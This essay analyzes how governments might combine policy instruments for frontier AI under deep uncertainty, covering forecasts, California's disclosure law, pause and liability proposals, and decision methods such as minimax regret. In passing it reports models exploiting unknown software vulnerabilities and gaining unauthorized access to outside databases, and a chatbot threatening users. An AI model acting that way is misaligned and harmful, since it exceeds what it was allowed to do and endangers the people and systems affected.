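# Choosing policy instrument mixes for frontier AI under deep uncertainty

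## What is a policy instrument mix, and what makes uncertainty about frontier AI deep?

A policy instrument, or tool, is a technique that a government uses to reach a goal, such as a reporting duty, a license, a grant or an inspectorate. Governments seldom rely on one alone. An instrument mix is the set of instruments that act on the same problem at the same time, whether or not anyone designed them together. Road safety, for instance, depends on speed limits, driving tests, vehicle standards, compulsory insurance and police patrols, which different bodies introduced over many decades.

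Frontier AI is a much newer object of policy. *Deciding How to Respond* (Fourie, 2025) uses a common definition from a 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, which covers highly capable foundation models that could be dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety and global security. Foundation models are trained on broad data and can then be adapted to many tasks. Because the definition covers models for what they might be able to do, a government may have to set rules for a model before anyone knows whether it is that dangerous. The government then has to choose a mix of tools that work well together while knowing rather little about the models they are meant to govern.

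### Tools, mixes and how to judge them

In 1983 the political scientist Christopher Hood sorted policy instruments by the government resource they use: nodality, authority, treasure or organization. Nodality is a government's position at the center of information flows, which it uses when it publishes test results for current models or collects reports of AI accidents. Authority is legal power. The European Union's AI Act relies on it to impose different obligations on AI systems in each of four risk groups, from minimal to unacceptable. Treasure is money, which the US Department of Energy used in 2025 for nine new supercomputers with joint public and private funding, according to the Georgetown University research center CSET (2025). Organization means the government's own staff and institutions, such as the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models.

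A rival scheme, which Evert Vedung, Marie-Louise Bemelmans-Videc and Ray Rist published in 1998, has only three classes: carrots, sticks and sermons. According to Fourie, sticks largely coincide with Hood's authority, sermons mostly with nodality, and carrots with treasure and part of organization. The three-part scheme is easy to remember and directs attention to the pressure a tool puts on its target. However, it has no natural place for a public laboratory, which helps the government find things out without rewarding, ordering or exhorting anyone. Hood's scheme fits frontier AI better because so much of the problem is finding things out. His classes overlap in practice. For example, a duty to disclose test results rests on law but works by spreading knowledge, so it makes sense to treat it as an information tool.

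*Patching vs Packaging in Policy Formulation* (Howlett and Rayner, 2013) traces early research on instruments, which looked for the right tool or the right order of tools. In 1952 the economist Jan Tinbergen proposed that the number of tools should roughly equal the number of goals, because surplus tools cost money to run and require information. In the 1970s and early 1980s Bruce Doern, Richard Phidd and Seymour Wilson added that governments should begin with the least coercive tool, perhaps a study or a public appeal, and move up to spending and then regulation only as far as resistance requires. They assumed that tools are more or less interchangeable, so that any of them could do any job at some price.

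Neither rule fits actual policy very well. Tinbergen himself expected complicated policies to use mixes in which the number of tools need not match the number of goals. Kenneth Woodside objected to the ladder of coercion, arguing that governments sometimes take a hard line from the start, depending on whom they are dealing with and what the problem is. Tools also affect one another. A voluntary scheme may work differently alongside a mandatory rule, so studying either one alone can mislead. The assumption that tools are interchangeable looks especially weak for frontier AI, because a grant for safety research does not reveal what an unreleased model can do, and a disclosure duty does not by itself stop a dangerous release.

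Once researchers took the whole mix as their object, they needed ways to tell a good one from a bad one. Howlett and Rayner set out three tests:

- Consistency: the tools reinforce each other in pursuit of a goal and do not undermine each other. A law that asks developers to report near misses fails this test if another law turns every report into evidence against them.
- Coherence: the goals can logically coexist. A government that wants its companies to build the most capable models as fast as possible, and also wants no model to outrun its developer's ability to monitor it, has two goals that may collide.
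- Congruence: goals and tools pull in the same direction. Public supercomputers serve the goal of speed directly, but they serve the goal of monitoring only if safety researchers get time on them.

These tests are less clear in practice than in theory. Scholars still disagree about how to distinguish consistency from coherence. Howlett and Rayner report that mixes that have developed over a long time often do poorly on all three tests.

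Two governments can also choose the same instruments and end up with quite different policies because they calibrate them differently. Calibration means setting whom an instrument covers, how strict it is, what triggers it and how long it lasts. *The Elements of Effective Program Design* (Howlett, Mukherjee and Rayner, 2014) gives the example of the US Conservation Reserve Program, which paid a total of about $1.8 billion a year, under contracts with almost 700,000 farmers and landowners, to keep 26.8 million acres of sensitive land out of production. The goal was to protect the benefits that people get from natural systems, and the instrument was a conditional payment. The calibrations were the yearly rate, the length of the contract and the rules on who could enroll. In an AI licensing law, the equivalent would be the amount of computing power above which a developer needs a license, or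 the test result that obliges it to stop. The choice of threshold can determine most of the law's effect, even if legislators spend far longer debating whether to require licenses at all.

Mixes also change after their adoption. Howlett and Rayner, building on work by the political scientist Kathleen Thelen and others, distinguish these processes:

- Layering: a government adds new tools or goals and leaves the old ones in place.
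- Drift: the mix stays the same while its surroundings change, so that its effects change too.
- Conversion: the tools stay largely the same, but the government turns them to new goals.
- Replacement: the government sweeps the old mix away and designs a new one.

Replacement gives designers the most freedom, but it is rare because existing tools acquire defenders. Layering is probably the most common, and AI law already has examples of it. Howlett and Rayner describe drift as something people cause deliberately, by blocking an update because leaving the policy unchanged suits them. With frontier AI, drift can also happen without anyone blocking an update. A threshold that caught only the strongest models in one year may catch many ordinary ones two years later, or may miss a dangerous model that needed less computing power to train.

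Policy researchers know more about how to describe instrument mixes than about how well they perform. They can count the instruments in a mix, and they have begun to measure how demanding each one is, mostly by the degree of coercion involved. They cannot yet say how many instruments a mix should have, or how much consistency, coherence and congruence it needs to succeed. Some studies associate certain kinds of mix with better results, but outcomes have many other causes, and instruments affect them only indirectly. There is little evidence on whether it matters how quickly measures follow one another, or on what happens when the targets of a rule evade it or game it. Researchers have produced many case studies of calibration but have found hardly any general patterns. These gaps exist even in fields such as environmental and education policy, where governments have used and adjusted instruments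 for decades.

### Risk and deep uncertainty

Under risk, a decision-maker does not know what will happen but can list the possible outcomes and give them probabilities that the parties accept. A motor insurer cannot name the drivers who will crash next year, yet it can say fairly closely how many will. With that kind of knowledge there is a standard way to compare policies. The expected loss under a policy *a* is

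$$E[L \mid a] = \sum_s p(s)\, L(a,s)$$

where *s* runs over the possible states of the world, *p(s)* is the probability of each state, and *L(a,s)* is the loss that remains in that state if the government adopts the policy, including the policy's own cost. The best policy is the one with the lowest total.

Deep uncertainty means that the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works, how likely the outcomes are or how to value them. If nobody understands the system, the list of states is incomplete and the link from policy to result is a guess. If the parties dispute the probabilities, the formula has no single *p*, and if they dispute values, it has no single *L*.

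A hypothetical case shows how the middle failure alone can undermine the formula. Suppose a licensing rule costs $10 billion and would prevent a disaster that costs $1 trillion. The rule is worth having if the chance of the disaster without it is above 1 percent. Now suppose one group of experts puts that chance at 0.1 percent and another at 10 percent, and no available evidence can show either group to be wrong. Under the formula, the rule is worth having at 10 percent but not at 0.1 percent. It is also worth having at the average of the two figures, but only someone who already trusts both groups about equally has a reason to use the average. Researchers have developed other methods for such cases, most of which are designed to find policies that do tolerably well whichever group is right.

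### What present models can do

Frontier AI involves three separate unknowns: what present models can do, what later ones will do and when, and what harm will follow. More testing may not settle the first. On November 20, 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities were rising fast and becoming harder to measure.

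METR gives models tasks that people have also completed, and rates each task's difficulty by how long the people took. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying an account in MIT Technology Review, reports that the November results depended heavily on the type of task. Models did best on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as coding, and worse on tasks that called for judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So the question "how capable is this model?" has no single answer, and a regulator who measures only coding will get a high score that is weak evidence of the model's other abilities.

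Outsiders also see only part of the evidence. In the fall of 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave METR deep access to internal data so that METR could estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic then redacted a majority of the evidence METR considered most informative. A government with the power to demand documents could obtain that evidence, but it could not so easily settle what the evidence means. Much of it allowed several plausible interpretations, and the researchers at METR and Anthropic who had seen it remained significantly uncertain about how to put it together.

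### What later models will do, and when

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a scenario called *AI 2027* in 2025, in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. The group's later revisions show how unstable careful forecasts have been. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo judged in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and they raised that estimate to about 75 percent after later data. Yet their forecast dates were already moving earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. A leading company with an automated coder would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported only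 slight further change in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and said they felt somewhat more confident.

Less than three months later, they had to revise their forecast sharply. On November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would likely arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately and substantially slowed development. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human team without AI. Kokotajlo, previously the most bullish of them, had given it even odds of arriving before 2029.

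The biggest reason for the change was METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was progressing at about twice its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times that rate would be unsurprising, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues converted this into an AI-driven speedup of 1.7 times. In August, even their most aggressive model implied less than a 4 percent chance of a speedup that large by November.

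These forecasts state probabilities, but the uncertainty is more than ordinary risk, because the spread comes from the choice of model and no agreed probability distribution covers that choice. The forecasters' methods for dating the same milestone disagree despite using much the same evidence: one version of the main model gives a median of February 2027, while a simple projection of how much faster staff say AI makes them gives mid-2028. Events with a probability under 4 percent do happen, so a single miss doesn't refute a forecast, but the forecasters treated this one as a failure of their model, looked for the cause and reached no strong conclusion. The headline forecast also calls for caution. It relies on one report whose best evidence is secret, and its authors warned that they had written in a hurry and might have made errors. They also advocate a pause in frontier development.

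The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had also expected a smaller speedup than METR estimated, only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz was not surprised by METR's estimate.

A second body of evidence came in the same month, when Pachocki (2026) released OpenAI's internal record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining is the first stage of a language model's training, in which it learns to predict text. The loss is the average of −log *p* over a sample of text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. A lower loss means better prediction. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the company had kept out of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining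 loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the record and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast.

People disagree about what the numbers mean. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong, offers the mundane explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied the accumulated research all at once. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might come from how OpenAI measured it. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) doubts this but grants that it is possible, since the sample is small and OpenAI changed how its models split text into pieces during the period. These explanations imply different forecasts. If a backlog caused the jump, the fast decline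 should fade as the backlog runs out. If AI is doing a growing share of the research, the decline could continue or steepen. If the measurement is at fault, there may have been no jump of this size.

Other measures do not settle the matter. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and pointed out that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. That omission is large. As Mowshowitz observes, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in loss in OpenAI's record, although almost three years separate them. Two composite capability indexes, ECI and MCI, show no break in trend to match the one in OpenAI's loss, and METR researchers have so far offered only a hypothesis about why, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet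 och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The research group Epoch AI found a similar split when it examined an earlier acceleration, around the arrival of models that reason at length before answering. One of its four measures fitted a single straight line, with no speedup. All sides agree that models are improving quickly, but they disagree about whether the improvement is speeding up, by how much and why. A legislator needs all three answers to decide how soon a rule will need review.

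### What harm follows

Even if we knew everything a model could do, we would still be uncertain about its effects, because those depend on who uses it, for what, and what defenses other people have. For example, Fourie notes that AI tools are linked to higher productivity, but that heavy use may also erode users' skills over the medium to long term. He also cites a review of just over 100 AI safety evaluations, which preliminarily found that no single evaluation can reliably measure a system's impact on society. In the case of misinformation, a test can measure how often a model's statements are accurate, but no test of the model can measure the possible harm, which is a change in what a population believes and how it acts politically.

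At the other extreme, Mowshowitz expects that very fast automation of AI research would probably end in everyone's death. There are no past cases from which to estimate a frequency, so the argument has to rely on models of how such systems would behave, and those models are also disputed.

People who agree on the facts still disagree over values. Most regulation of AI starts from risk, and Fourie thinks this omits half of what matters, since a rule that prevents harm may also prevent a benefit. He points to the European Commission's 2021 assessment for the AI Act, which listed six problems for the law to solve. Only one concerned the danger of using AI too little, and the Commission framed it as a matter of Europe's competitiveness.

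## Should a government act before the evidence is in?

A government that regulates frontier AI early may lock in the wrong policy, while one that waits may act only after serious harm. *Regulating Under Uncertainty* (2024), from Stanford's Program on Governance of Emerging Technologies, notes that most of the people who understand the technology work for private companies, so a government that decides to regulate may still be unable to design or enforce a good rule.

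### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge described this problem well before frontier AI, in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. He argued that society can still control a technology while it is young, but nobody yet knows enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, control has become "costly and slow". *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) reviews his argument.

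Taken literally, this would make good regulation close to impossible, but regulators have done better than that. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, points out that new technologies often cause harm in familiar ways. Regulators did not need to foresee every change in car design to understand exhaust gases, so they could act late on air pollution and still reduce it. Acting late works only if nature can absorb the harm in the meantime without suddenly collapsing. The risks of nuclear power and civil aviation were harder to calculate, but the operators were few and competent, and could build in several layers of protection.

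Frontier AI looks like a hard case because it has two traits that the article associates with technologies among the most difficult to manage. Its capabilities are broad and poorly defined, and its risks depend heavily on how people respond to it. Only a few companies train the strongest models, which is a helpful feature that frontier AI shares with nuclear power. But that advantage is lost for any model whose weights (the numbers that hold what it learned in training) anyone can freely download.

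Collingridge did not think control was hopeless. As Genus and Stirling explain, he advised societies to prefer technologies whose mistakes they could correct, and to keep several technical options available so that they did not depend on any one. He also worried about relying on a few very large units with specialized, expensive infrastructure, which describes frontier AI fairly well. This concentration makes the industry easier to inspect, but it may also make it harder to redirect.

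### The value of keeping options open

Economists have a more formal version of the same advice. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that someone who expects to learn more later should count the loss of future choices against any irreversible step. Economists call the value of keeping those choices option value. People often cite it in favor of caution, because nobody can recall a dangerous model once copies have spread. But a law can also be hard to undo, and in that case option value favors delaying it.

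A simple model shows how these considerations pull against each other. Suppose a government will learn in a year whether a new type of model is dangerous, and it can either adopt a strict rule now or wait for the answer. Acting now has the lower expected loss if

$$p\,q\,H > c + (1-p)\,r\,K$$

Here *p* is the probability that the models are dangerous, and *q* is the chance that, if they are, the harm comes before a late rule could take effect. *H* is the harm an early rule would have prevented. The rule's first-year cost is *c*, *r* is the chance that the government fails to repeal the rule after learning that it was unnecessary, and *K* is the cost of keeping it in that case.

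With invented values of 10 percent for *p*, 50 percent for *q*, $1 trillion for *H*, $10 billion for *c* and $200 billion for *K*, the expected loss from waiting is $50 billion. If the government can certainly repeal the rule, acting now costs $10 billion and is better. If there is an even chance that the rule will stick, acting now costs $100 billion and waiting is better. Even with the same technology, waiting becomes the better choice once *r* passes about 22 percent. Better warning can also change the choice. If *q* falls to 5 percent, waiting costs $5 billion, which is less than even a fully repealable rule.

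There are no agreed values for these quantities for frontier AI, so the model can't settle whether to act now or wait. It does show why people who agree about the danger can disagree about timing. The model also assumes that the truth will come out within a year whatever the government does, which causes many of the problems discussed below. If nobody is collecting the evidence, waiting has no option value.

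Some evidence on warning time and reversibility comes from the slow pace of legislation. Moses (2026) notes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that a California bill ordinarily takes effect the following January, and that acting faster requires a two-thirds vote or a special route such as an executive order. Winter and Bullock (2026) report in *Radical Optionality* that the US Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. Forecasts can change much faster, as the AI Futures Project's did in the fall of 2026.

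Some policy instruments are much easier to reverse than others. President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI in January 2025, and a proposed federal reporting rule that stemmed from it also lapsed. Statutes are harder to change. Winter and Bullock give the example of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. That figure excludes much of the cost of developing a model, so the comparison is loose, but changing the threshold would have required a new bill.

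### Evidence first

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required safety tests, yearly outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. He then asked three academic leaders for advice, which led to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025). The report recommends an approach it calls "trust but verify". The mix consists mainly of information tools, backed by enough legal authority to make companies comply. Developers disclose their safety practices, outside evaluators check them, the law protects employees who report dangers, and a public system collects reports of harm. Companies get some trust because they know the most about their models, but their claims need checking because they have commercial reasons to describe the models favorably.

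This policy allows a government to act before a disaster happens. Bommasani and colleagues count simulations, adversarial tests and comparisons with other technologies as evidence, and observe that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict the damage. They also warn that the chance to act can pass. The early internet's designers built it for a small community of people who trusted each other, and the resulting security weaknesses still affect users.

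California adopted much of this approach in 2025 with SB 53, which requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer again as lead writer, presents the law as a way to ease the dilemma by generating evidence for later policy. Some of that evidence arrived in the year after the law passed, when models found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorized access to outside databases. The report concludes that California still needs better evaluators, fuller reporting of serious incidents to the government, and some way to address the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research.

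The weak point of a disclosure law is that it does not by itself specify how much evidence should lead to which binding rule, so every tightening needs a new political decision. In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend policies on mandatory independent verification, auditors embedded in companies and kill switches, according to Moses. On November 18 his office announced next steps on mandatory standards in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). California was reconsidering outside audits and shutdown powers about two years after Newsom had vetoed a bill that contained both. Supporters can argue that the approach worked as intended because the state now knows more than it did, while critics can argue that the state lost two years.

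Both descriptions are fair, and which one matters more depends on how much warning a government gets. Waiting for evidence makes sense if danger appears in stages, through test results and survivable incidents, and if legislators can respond before a much worse stage arrives. Supporters of waiting must also believe that removing a mistaken rule would be harder than adding a missing one.

### Can a demand for evidence become an excuse?

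In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that demands for evidence can delay the rules that would produce it. The examples they criticize include Newsom's veto, in which he called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science", and a 2024 article in which seventeen academics argued that the risks should meet a high evidentiary standard before governments adopt "highly committal" policy. Five of the seventeen later worked on the California report.

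Part of the argument for acting early is historical. In 1965 a cancer doctor urged the US Congress not to act on smoking without reasonably positive evidence, and in 1990 Fred Singer called climate science too uncertain to justify drastic action. Casper and colleagues print such statements beside a 2024 letter from members of Congress on AI regulation and invite readers to guess which is which. The resemblance is uncomfortable, but it doesn't prove the letter wrong, because people also ask for evidence when it really is missing.

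Their argument about where evidence comes from is stronger. Companies choose what to release, and Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Researchers study what they can measure, which leaves out many effects on society. A clean record may also be weak evidence of safety when the feared event is rare. NASA's space shuttle Challenger exploded after nine successful launches. Companies also have a reason not to document dangers, because lawyers warn them that an opponent in court can use any written record. If so, a government that simply waits may know little more in a year than it does today.

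Casper and colleagues separate two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, for example by banning the deployment of certain models. Process regulation governs how developers go about their work. It might require them to register models, assess risks and report incidents. The researchers say a lack of knowledge can justify postponing a substantive rule, but is a reason to adopt process rules sooner. They list 15 process measures. In February 2025, none of the seven jurisdictions they compared fully required independent risk assessments.

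The California report in effect replies to this argument and accepts most of it. It also uses tobacco and fossil fuels as cautionary cases, counts predictions as evidence, and recommends many of the same disclosure measures, but it does not assume that AI companies share the motives of tobacco companies. The analogy is also limited because tobacco companies already had proof of harm in their own files, whereas the decisive evidence about a future model may not exist yet. This history is therefore a good reason to require companies to disclose their files, but a weaker reason to ban their products.

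Others object that process rules are burdensome and will lead to heavier ones. Casper and colleagues answer that the largest developers have already promised to do much of what the rules would require, and that heavier rules would follow only if the new information persuaded policymakers. The second answer is a little too optimistic, since policymakers can misread information or act on public alarm, but that risk seems a poor reason to keep a government uninformed.

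The dispute has also been personal. Casper and colleagues found that five of the seventeen academics had industry ties that the article did not disclose, and call this a red flag. A general note about unlisted affiliations appeared in the article in October 2024, but it did not name them. Such ties are a reason to check an argument carefully, but they don't refute it. On policy, the two camps now nearly agree about disclosure but still disagree about how much evidence should justify a binding limit, and neither has proposed a standard.

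### Build capacity now, decide later

Winter and Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now and prepare to regulate well. They start from four assumptions:

- There is a real possibility within ten years of "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
- Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do or how best to govern them.
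- A technology with major military uses will inevitably need some government oversight.
- Building the institutions for that oversight takes years.

Their mix relies much more on organizational and funding tools than California's does. Governments would hire more experts than their current duties require, test models themselves, and fund the development of independent evaluators. Developers would report sensitive information privately to a national agency and publish the rest. Any binding rules would be flexible, and some would take effect only after a trigger, an observable event fixed in advance. In the model above, a prepared government needs less warning, so *q* falls. Rules that an agency can update are less likely to stay in force after they stop making sense, so *r* also falls.

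Winter and Bullock call the strategy radical because they would spend almost without limit on it. They argue that even a measure with a 95 percent chance of being useless is worth funding if it has a 5 percent chance of making such a large transition go better. This resembles the precautionary reasoning they reject elsewhere, in which high stakes justify action despite low odds. Their strategy differs in that it uses taxpayers' money and requires almost nothing of innovators.

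A libertarian may reply that a government equipped to regulate AI will find more reasons to do so. Winter and Bullock admit the risk and rely on elected officials to supervise the agencies. They also left expanded emergency powers off their list because governments can abuse them. This answers part of the objection, since reporting duties and testing staff are hard to use for oppression, but building the capacity to regulate will probably still lead to more regulation.

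Timing is a more serious difficulty. In a shorter version of the argument, Bullock (2026) presents optionality as compatible with liability law, private regulators and other proposals, but one reader commented that the harder problem is deciding when to use the option. Winter and Bullock recommend conditional rules in general but do not say which event should end preparation. Their approach also depends on governments having enough warning to finish preparing. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, as the AI Futures Project now expects, agencies that began hiring in 2026 may have little to offer. Capacity can also disappear, as the federal reporting rule did after a change of president.

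### Strict limits or a pause first

Some people would give authority tools priority in the mix. The options range from a license that developers must earn by proving a system safe, to a moratorium on new data centers, to an international treaty against frontier development. The AI Futures Project's forecasters are among those who favor a pause. A pause would also need inspectors to detect violations and money for safety research, or the world might learn little while it lasts.

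The case for acting early rests on irreversibility. If *H* includes human extinction, even a small chance of it can outweigh a large and certain loss, because no later correction is possible. Delaying AI development looks mild by comparison, since a company that does not train a model this year can train it next year. Anyone who expects AI to take over its own development quickly has a further reason to act early, because the time between clear warning and disaster could be too short for any legislature to respond.

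Winter and Bullock accept that the argument from catastrophe is sound in theory but doubt that it supports restrictions in practice. Research would almost certainly continue in authoritarian states, so limits in democracies might not lower the overall risk. This is the most damaging objection to a pause in one country, and it explains why advocates look to treaties. Winter and Bullock also argue that powerful AI might prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war, so restricting it could also lead to catastrophe. If the losses from either choice are treated as infinite, comparing them gives no answer, and one has to argue about the actual probabilities.

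They also say that a treaty or a data center moratorium had no realistic chance of becoming law soon. That judgment about politics in April 2026 does not show that either policy would be wrong.

Advocates of strict limits must assume that warning may be short or absent, and that governments will lift a pause once it is no longer needed. The second assumption may be wrong. Winter and Bullock give the example of nuclear energy. They believe regulatory barriers kept this cleaner power off the market and probably contributed to hundreds of thousands of early deaths from air pollution. If a pause on AI lasted decades longer than needed, *K* could also be enormous.

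### Markets and existing law

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* (2024), written for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favors free markets, Bronwyn Howell argues that AI regulation usually tries to identify risks in advance and reduce them. This method suits older software with predictable behavior, but it can't prevent harms that nobody can foresee. Howell argues that generative AI will produce such harms because it interacts with complex human systems in countless ways. Society will learn about them only through use, so some harm is inevitable.

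Howell would write rules for particular uses, such as medical advice or lending, and would focus on remedying harm after it occurs, with insurance to cover unexpected losses. The mix therefore consists of existing law, compensation and private insurance, with few duties that apply to a model before anyone uses it. Other writers in this camp, such as Adam Thierer, would add voluntary standards. The approach does well on reversibility, because a mistake in a narrow rule for one use does less damage than a mistake in a general rule for all of them. It also accounts for the fact that some evidence comes only from letting people use a technology, which the other positions can overlook.

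Relying on liability and insurance assumes that harms will be small enough to compensate and gradual enough for courts and insurers to learn from them. To set a price, an insurer must estimate the number and size of claims, which takes the same knowledge that Howell says regulators lack. The insurer can cap its payouts, but then the developer bears the losses above the cap, and victims bear whatever the developer can't pay. No payment would help after the worst outcomes that people fear. Winter and Bullock make the same point by comparing AI to nuclear weapons, which hardly anyone would leave to the market. They suggest that AI enthusiasts' case against all new regulation often depends on an unstated doubt that AI will become so powerful.

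Courts can also punish a harm without removing its cause. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student, released a self-copying program that infected 5 to 10 percent of the computers on the internet within a day. He became the first person convicted under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, but the vulnerabilities his program had exposed remained, as Bommasani and colleagues recount.

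## How can a mix be chosen without agreed probabilities?

Defense planners prepare for a possible war even when they disagree about how likely it is. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), of the research organization RAND, recommend the same approach to advanced AI. Formal methods exist for putting it into practice.

### Minimax regret

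The simplest of these methods goes back to a 1951 paper by the statistician Leonard Savage. Regret is the amount by which a policy turns out worse than the best available policy for the future that actually arrives. If *L(a,s)* is again the loss under policy *a* in future *s*, the regret is

$$R(a,s) = L(a,s) - \min_{b} L(b,s)$$

where *b* runs over all the policies on the list. The government works out each policy's largest regret across the futures and adopts the policy for which that figure is smallest. No probabilities enter the calculation.

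An illustrative example with invented losses shows the steps. Suppose a government has narrowed its choice to these mixes:

- Disclosure only: developers publish their safety frameworks and report incidents.
- Licensing now: developers need a license before they train or release the strongest models.
- Triggered mix: developers disclose, the government funds independent evaluators, and a trigger activates further legal powers.

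AI may progress slowly, quickly with early warnings, or quickly with sudden harm. As before, the losses include the policy's own cost. The figures in parentheses are regrets.

| Mix | Slow progress | Fast, early warnings | Fast, sudden harm | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure only | 2 (0) | 40 (28) | 100 (60) | 60 |
| Licensing now | 20 (18) | 22 (10) | 40 (0) | 18 |
| Triggered mix | 5 (3) | 12 (0) | 60 (20) | 20 |

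Licensing narrowly wins. Its largest regret is 18, under slow progress, when the license turns out to have been an unnecessary burden. The triggered mix's largest regret is 20, under sudden harm, when its powers take effect too late. That gap is far smaller than the error in any real estimate of such losses, so the comparison is more useful to the government for deciding what to work on than for choosing a mix. The triggered mix would win if faster triggers cut its loss under sudden harm from 60 to below 58. A cut to 55, for example, would lower its largest regret to 15.

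The government could instead minimize its largest loss. In this table that rule also selects licensing, whose worst loss is 40. But suppose sudden harm would be so overwhelming that policy hardly mattered, with losses of 100 under disclosure, 98 under licensing and 99 under the triggered mix. The worst-loss rule would still select licensing because its worst loss is one point lower than the triggered mix's, even though its loss is 15 points higher if progress is slow. Under minimax regret the triggered mix wins easily, because its largest regret is only 3. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, give this kind of case as a main reason to prefer minimax regret. They also compared the two rules on random problems with two equally likely futures and three options, and found a small advantage for minimax regret. Its average loss was 0.329 on a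 scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.343 under the worst-loss rule.

Public bodies have a further reason to like the method, because their choices can determine whether particular companies succeed or fail, and a fixed procedure that uses no one's personal probabilities makes favoritism harder to allege. Anderson and Zachary report that the UK's National Grid used it every year to help decide which electricity network reinforcements to start. Minimax approaches also dominate theoretical work on choosing policies from data, according to *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026). In that work, however, the guarantee covers the procedure's average performance over the samples a researcher might have drawn, not the recommendation based on the one sample actually drawn.

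Anyone who uses minimax regret to choose a mix has to compare whole mixes, because assessing each instrument separately can give a different answer. Anderson and Zachary give an example with two identical projects. Doing either project causes a regret of 3 if one future arrives, and skipping it causes a regret of 4 if the other does. Each project is therefore worth doing when assessed alone, because 3 is less than 4. But when the two are assessed together, the largest regret is 6 for doing both, 8 for doing neither and 4 for doing just one, so doing one is the best choice. A government that assessed two AI tools separately could therefore adopt both, then drop one after assessing them jointly, even if neither tool affected how the other worked.

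### Robust Decision Making

With three mixes and three futures, a government can do the arithmetic by hand. Real policies face many more uncertainties, and the damaging combinations may be ones that nobody thought to list. Researchers at RAND developed Robust Decision Making (RDM) for such cases. As Lempert (2025) puts it in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, the aim is to make better decisions, not better predictions. The analysis runs in a loop:

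1. The parties agree on what counts as success, which policies are available and which facts are uncertain, and the analysts build a computer model that connects them.
2. Someone proposes a policy, often the one already in force.
3. The analysts run the model for hundreds or thousands of futures, each with a different combination of values for the uncertain facts.
4. They search the results for the conditions under which the policy fails.
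5. The parties revise the policy to deal with those conditions, and the analysts test it again.

The search in the fourth step is the most distinctive part. Suppose, with invented numbers, that analysts test the triggered mix in 10,000 futures. They vary the speed of AI progress, the months between the first clear warning and serious harm, the time regulators take to respond, and how honestly companies report. The mix fails in 1,500 futures. A search program then finds that 1,300 of those failures occur when the warning comes less than four months before serious harm and regulators need more than six months to act. These two conditions cover 87 percent of the failures. They hold in 1,600 futures, and the mix fails in 81 percent of those. In this example, the speed of AI progress matters less than how early the warning comes and how quickly regulators respond.

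People who disagree about the odds can still use that finding, because they can ask whether regulators could respond in three months if the legislature wrote the orders and the agency hired inspectors beforehand. In the table above, this sort of revision would reduce the loss under sudden harm from 60 to 55.

The analysts chose the range of each uncertain fact and how densely to sample it, so the 1,500 failures do not mean a 15 percent chance of failure. If they had included more futures with short warnings, they would have found more failures. The useful result is the description of the conditions under which failures occur.

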